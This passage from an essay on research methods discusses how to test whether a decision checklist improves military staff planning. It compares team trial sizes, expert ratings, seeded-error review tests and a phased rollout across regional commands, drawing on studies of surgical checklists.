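A trial of 186 teams would be very large for this field. *Sensemaking in the Fog of War* (Jensen and Brehmer, 2005) reports a study of 99 Swedish army captains in 16 teams, each of which had six hours to write part of a brigade order. A trial with 16 teams would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent. One college that tested 16 teams a year would need almost 12 years to reach 186, but six such colleges could do it in two. With six officers per team, the full trial would involve 1,116 officers.

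Even 186 teams would be too few to compare the checklist's effects in the two scenarios reliably. Detecting a 20-point difference between those effects would take roughly four times as many.

### Cheaper tests

Expert ratings can reduce the number of teams needed, because a score contains more information than a record of whether a plan changed. Researchers would need about 64 teams per group, instead of 93, to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation in the ratings. They would still count altered plans, but a college with few teams could make the ratings its main measure.

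Another option is for every team to plan twice, once with the checklist and once without. Similarly, in the Canadian study, two teams each used both the standard procedure and a new one over two days. Both teams finished faster on the second day, whichever procedure they used, so practice probably helped, but the scenario also changed between the days. Bruyn Martin and colleagues recommended more teams, at least three days and better-matched scenarios.

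This design is even harder to use with a checklist, because teams that have used the list can't forget its questions. It would be better for all teams to plan one scenario without the list, and for a randomly chosen half to receive it for the next. The results from the first scenario would help researchers account for differences in skill between teams. Researchers would also need a list the students don't already know, which would rule out the Chilcot Checklist at a British college.

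A quicker test could adapt the seeded-error tests for targeting software. Officers would each review 20 draft plans, some with deliberate faults, and half of the officers, chosen at random, would have the checklist. Forty officers would produce 800 judgments in a few days. This could show whether the checklist helps officers find faults in someone else's plan, but not whether they would change their own.

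Armed forces could also test a checklist on real decisions by introducing it in phases, as two Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Suppose a ministry has 12 regional commands, and none uses the list for the first three months. The ministry then picks three at random to start using it, and another three each quarter until all 12 have it. Until the last group starts, researchers compare the commands that have the list with those still waiting each quarter. This makes them less likely to mistake the effects of a crisis that hits every command for effects of the list.

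This design costs little because every command gets the list and nobody has to stage an exercise. But a crisis in one region could still distort the results, and officers who change jobs will take the questions with them. Plans from the same command also tend to resemble each other, so each additional plan provides less information. In a simple trial that randomised whole commands, with 10 plans from each and a modest correlation of 0.1 between plans from the same command, researchers would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many plans. They would need about 354 plans instead of 186, and 36 commands to supply them. A phased introduction can require fewer plans because it also compares each command with its own earlier plans, but 12 commands may still be too few to detect a moderate effect.

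The ministry would have to save dated drafts from the start so that researchers could see what changed after staff answered the questions. Counting completed forms would not be enough, since Ontario's hospitals reported using their surgical checklist almost every time without a clear fall in deaths. The ministry should also randomly choose the order in which commanders start using the checklist before asking for volunteers, because those most eager to go first are probably the ones whose staffs already question their plans.
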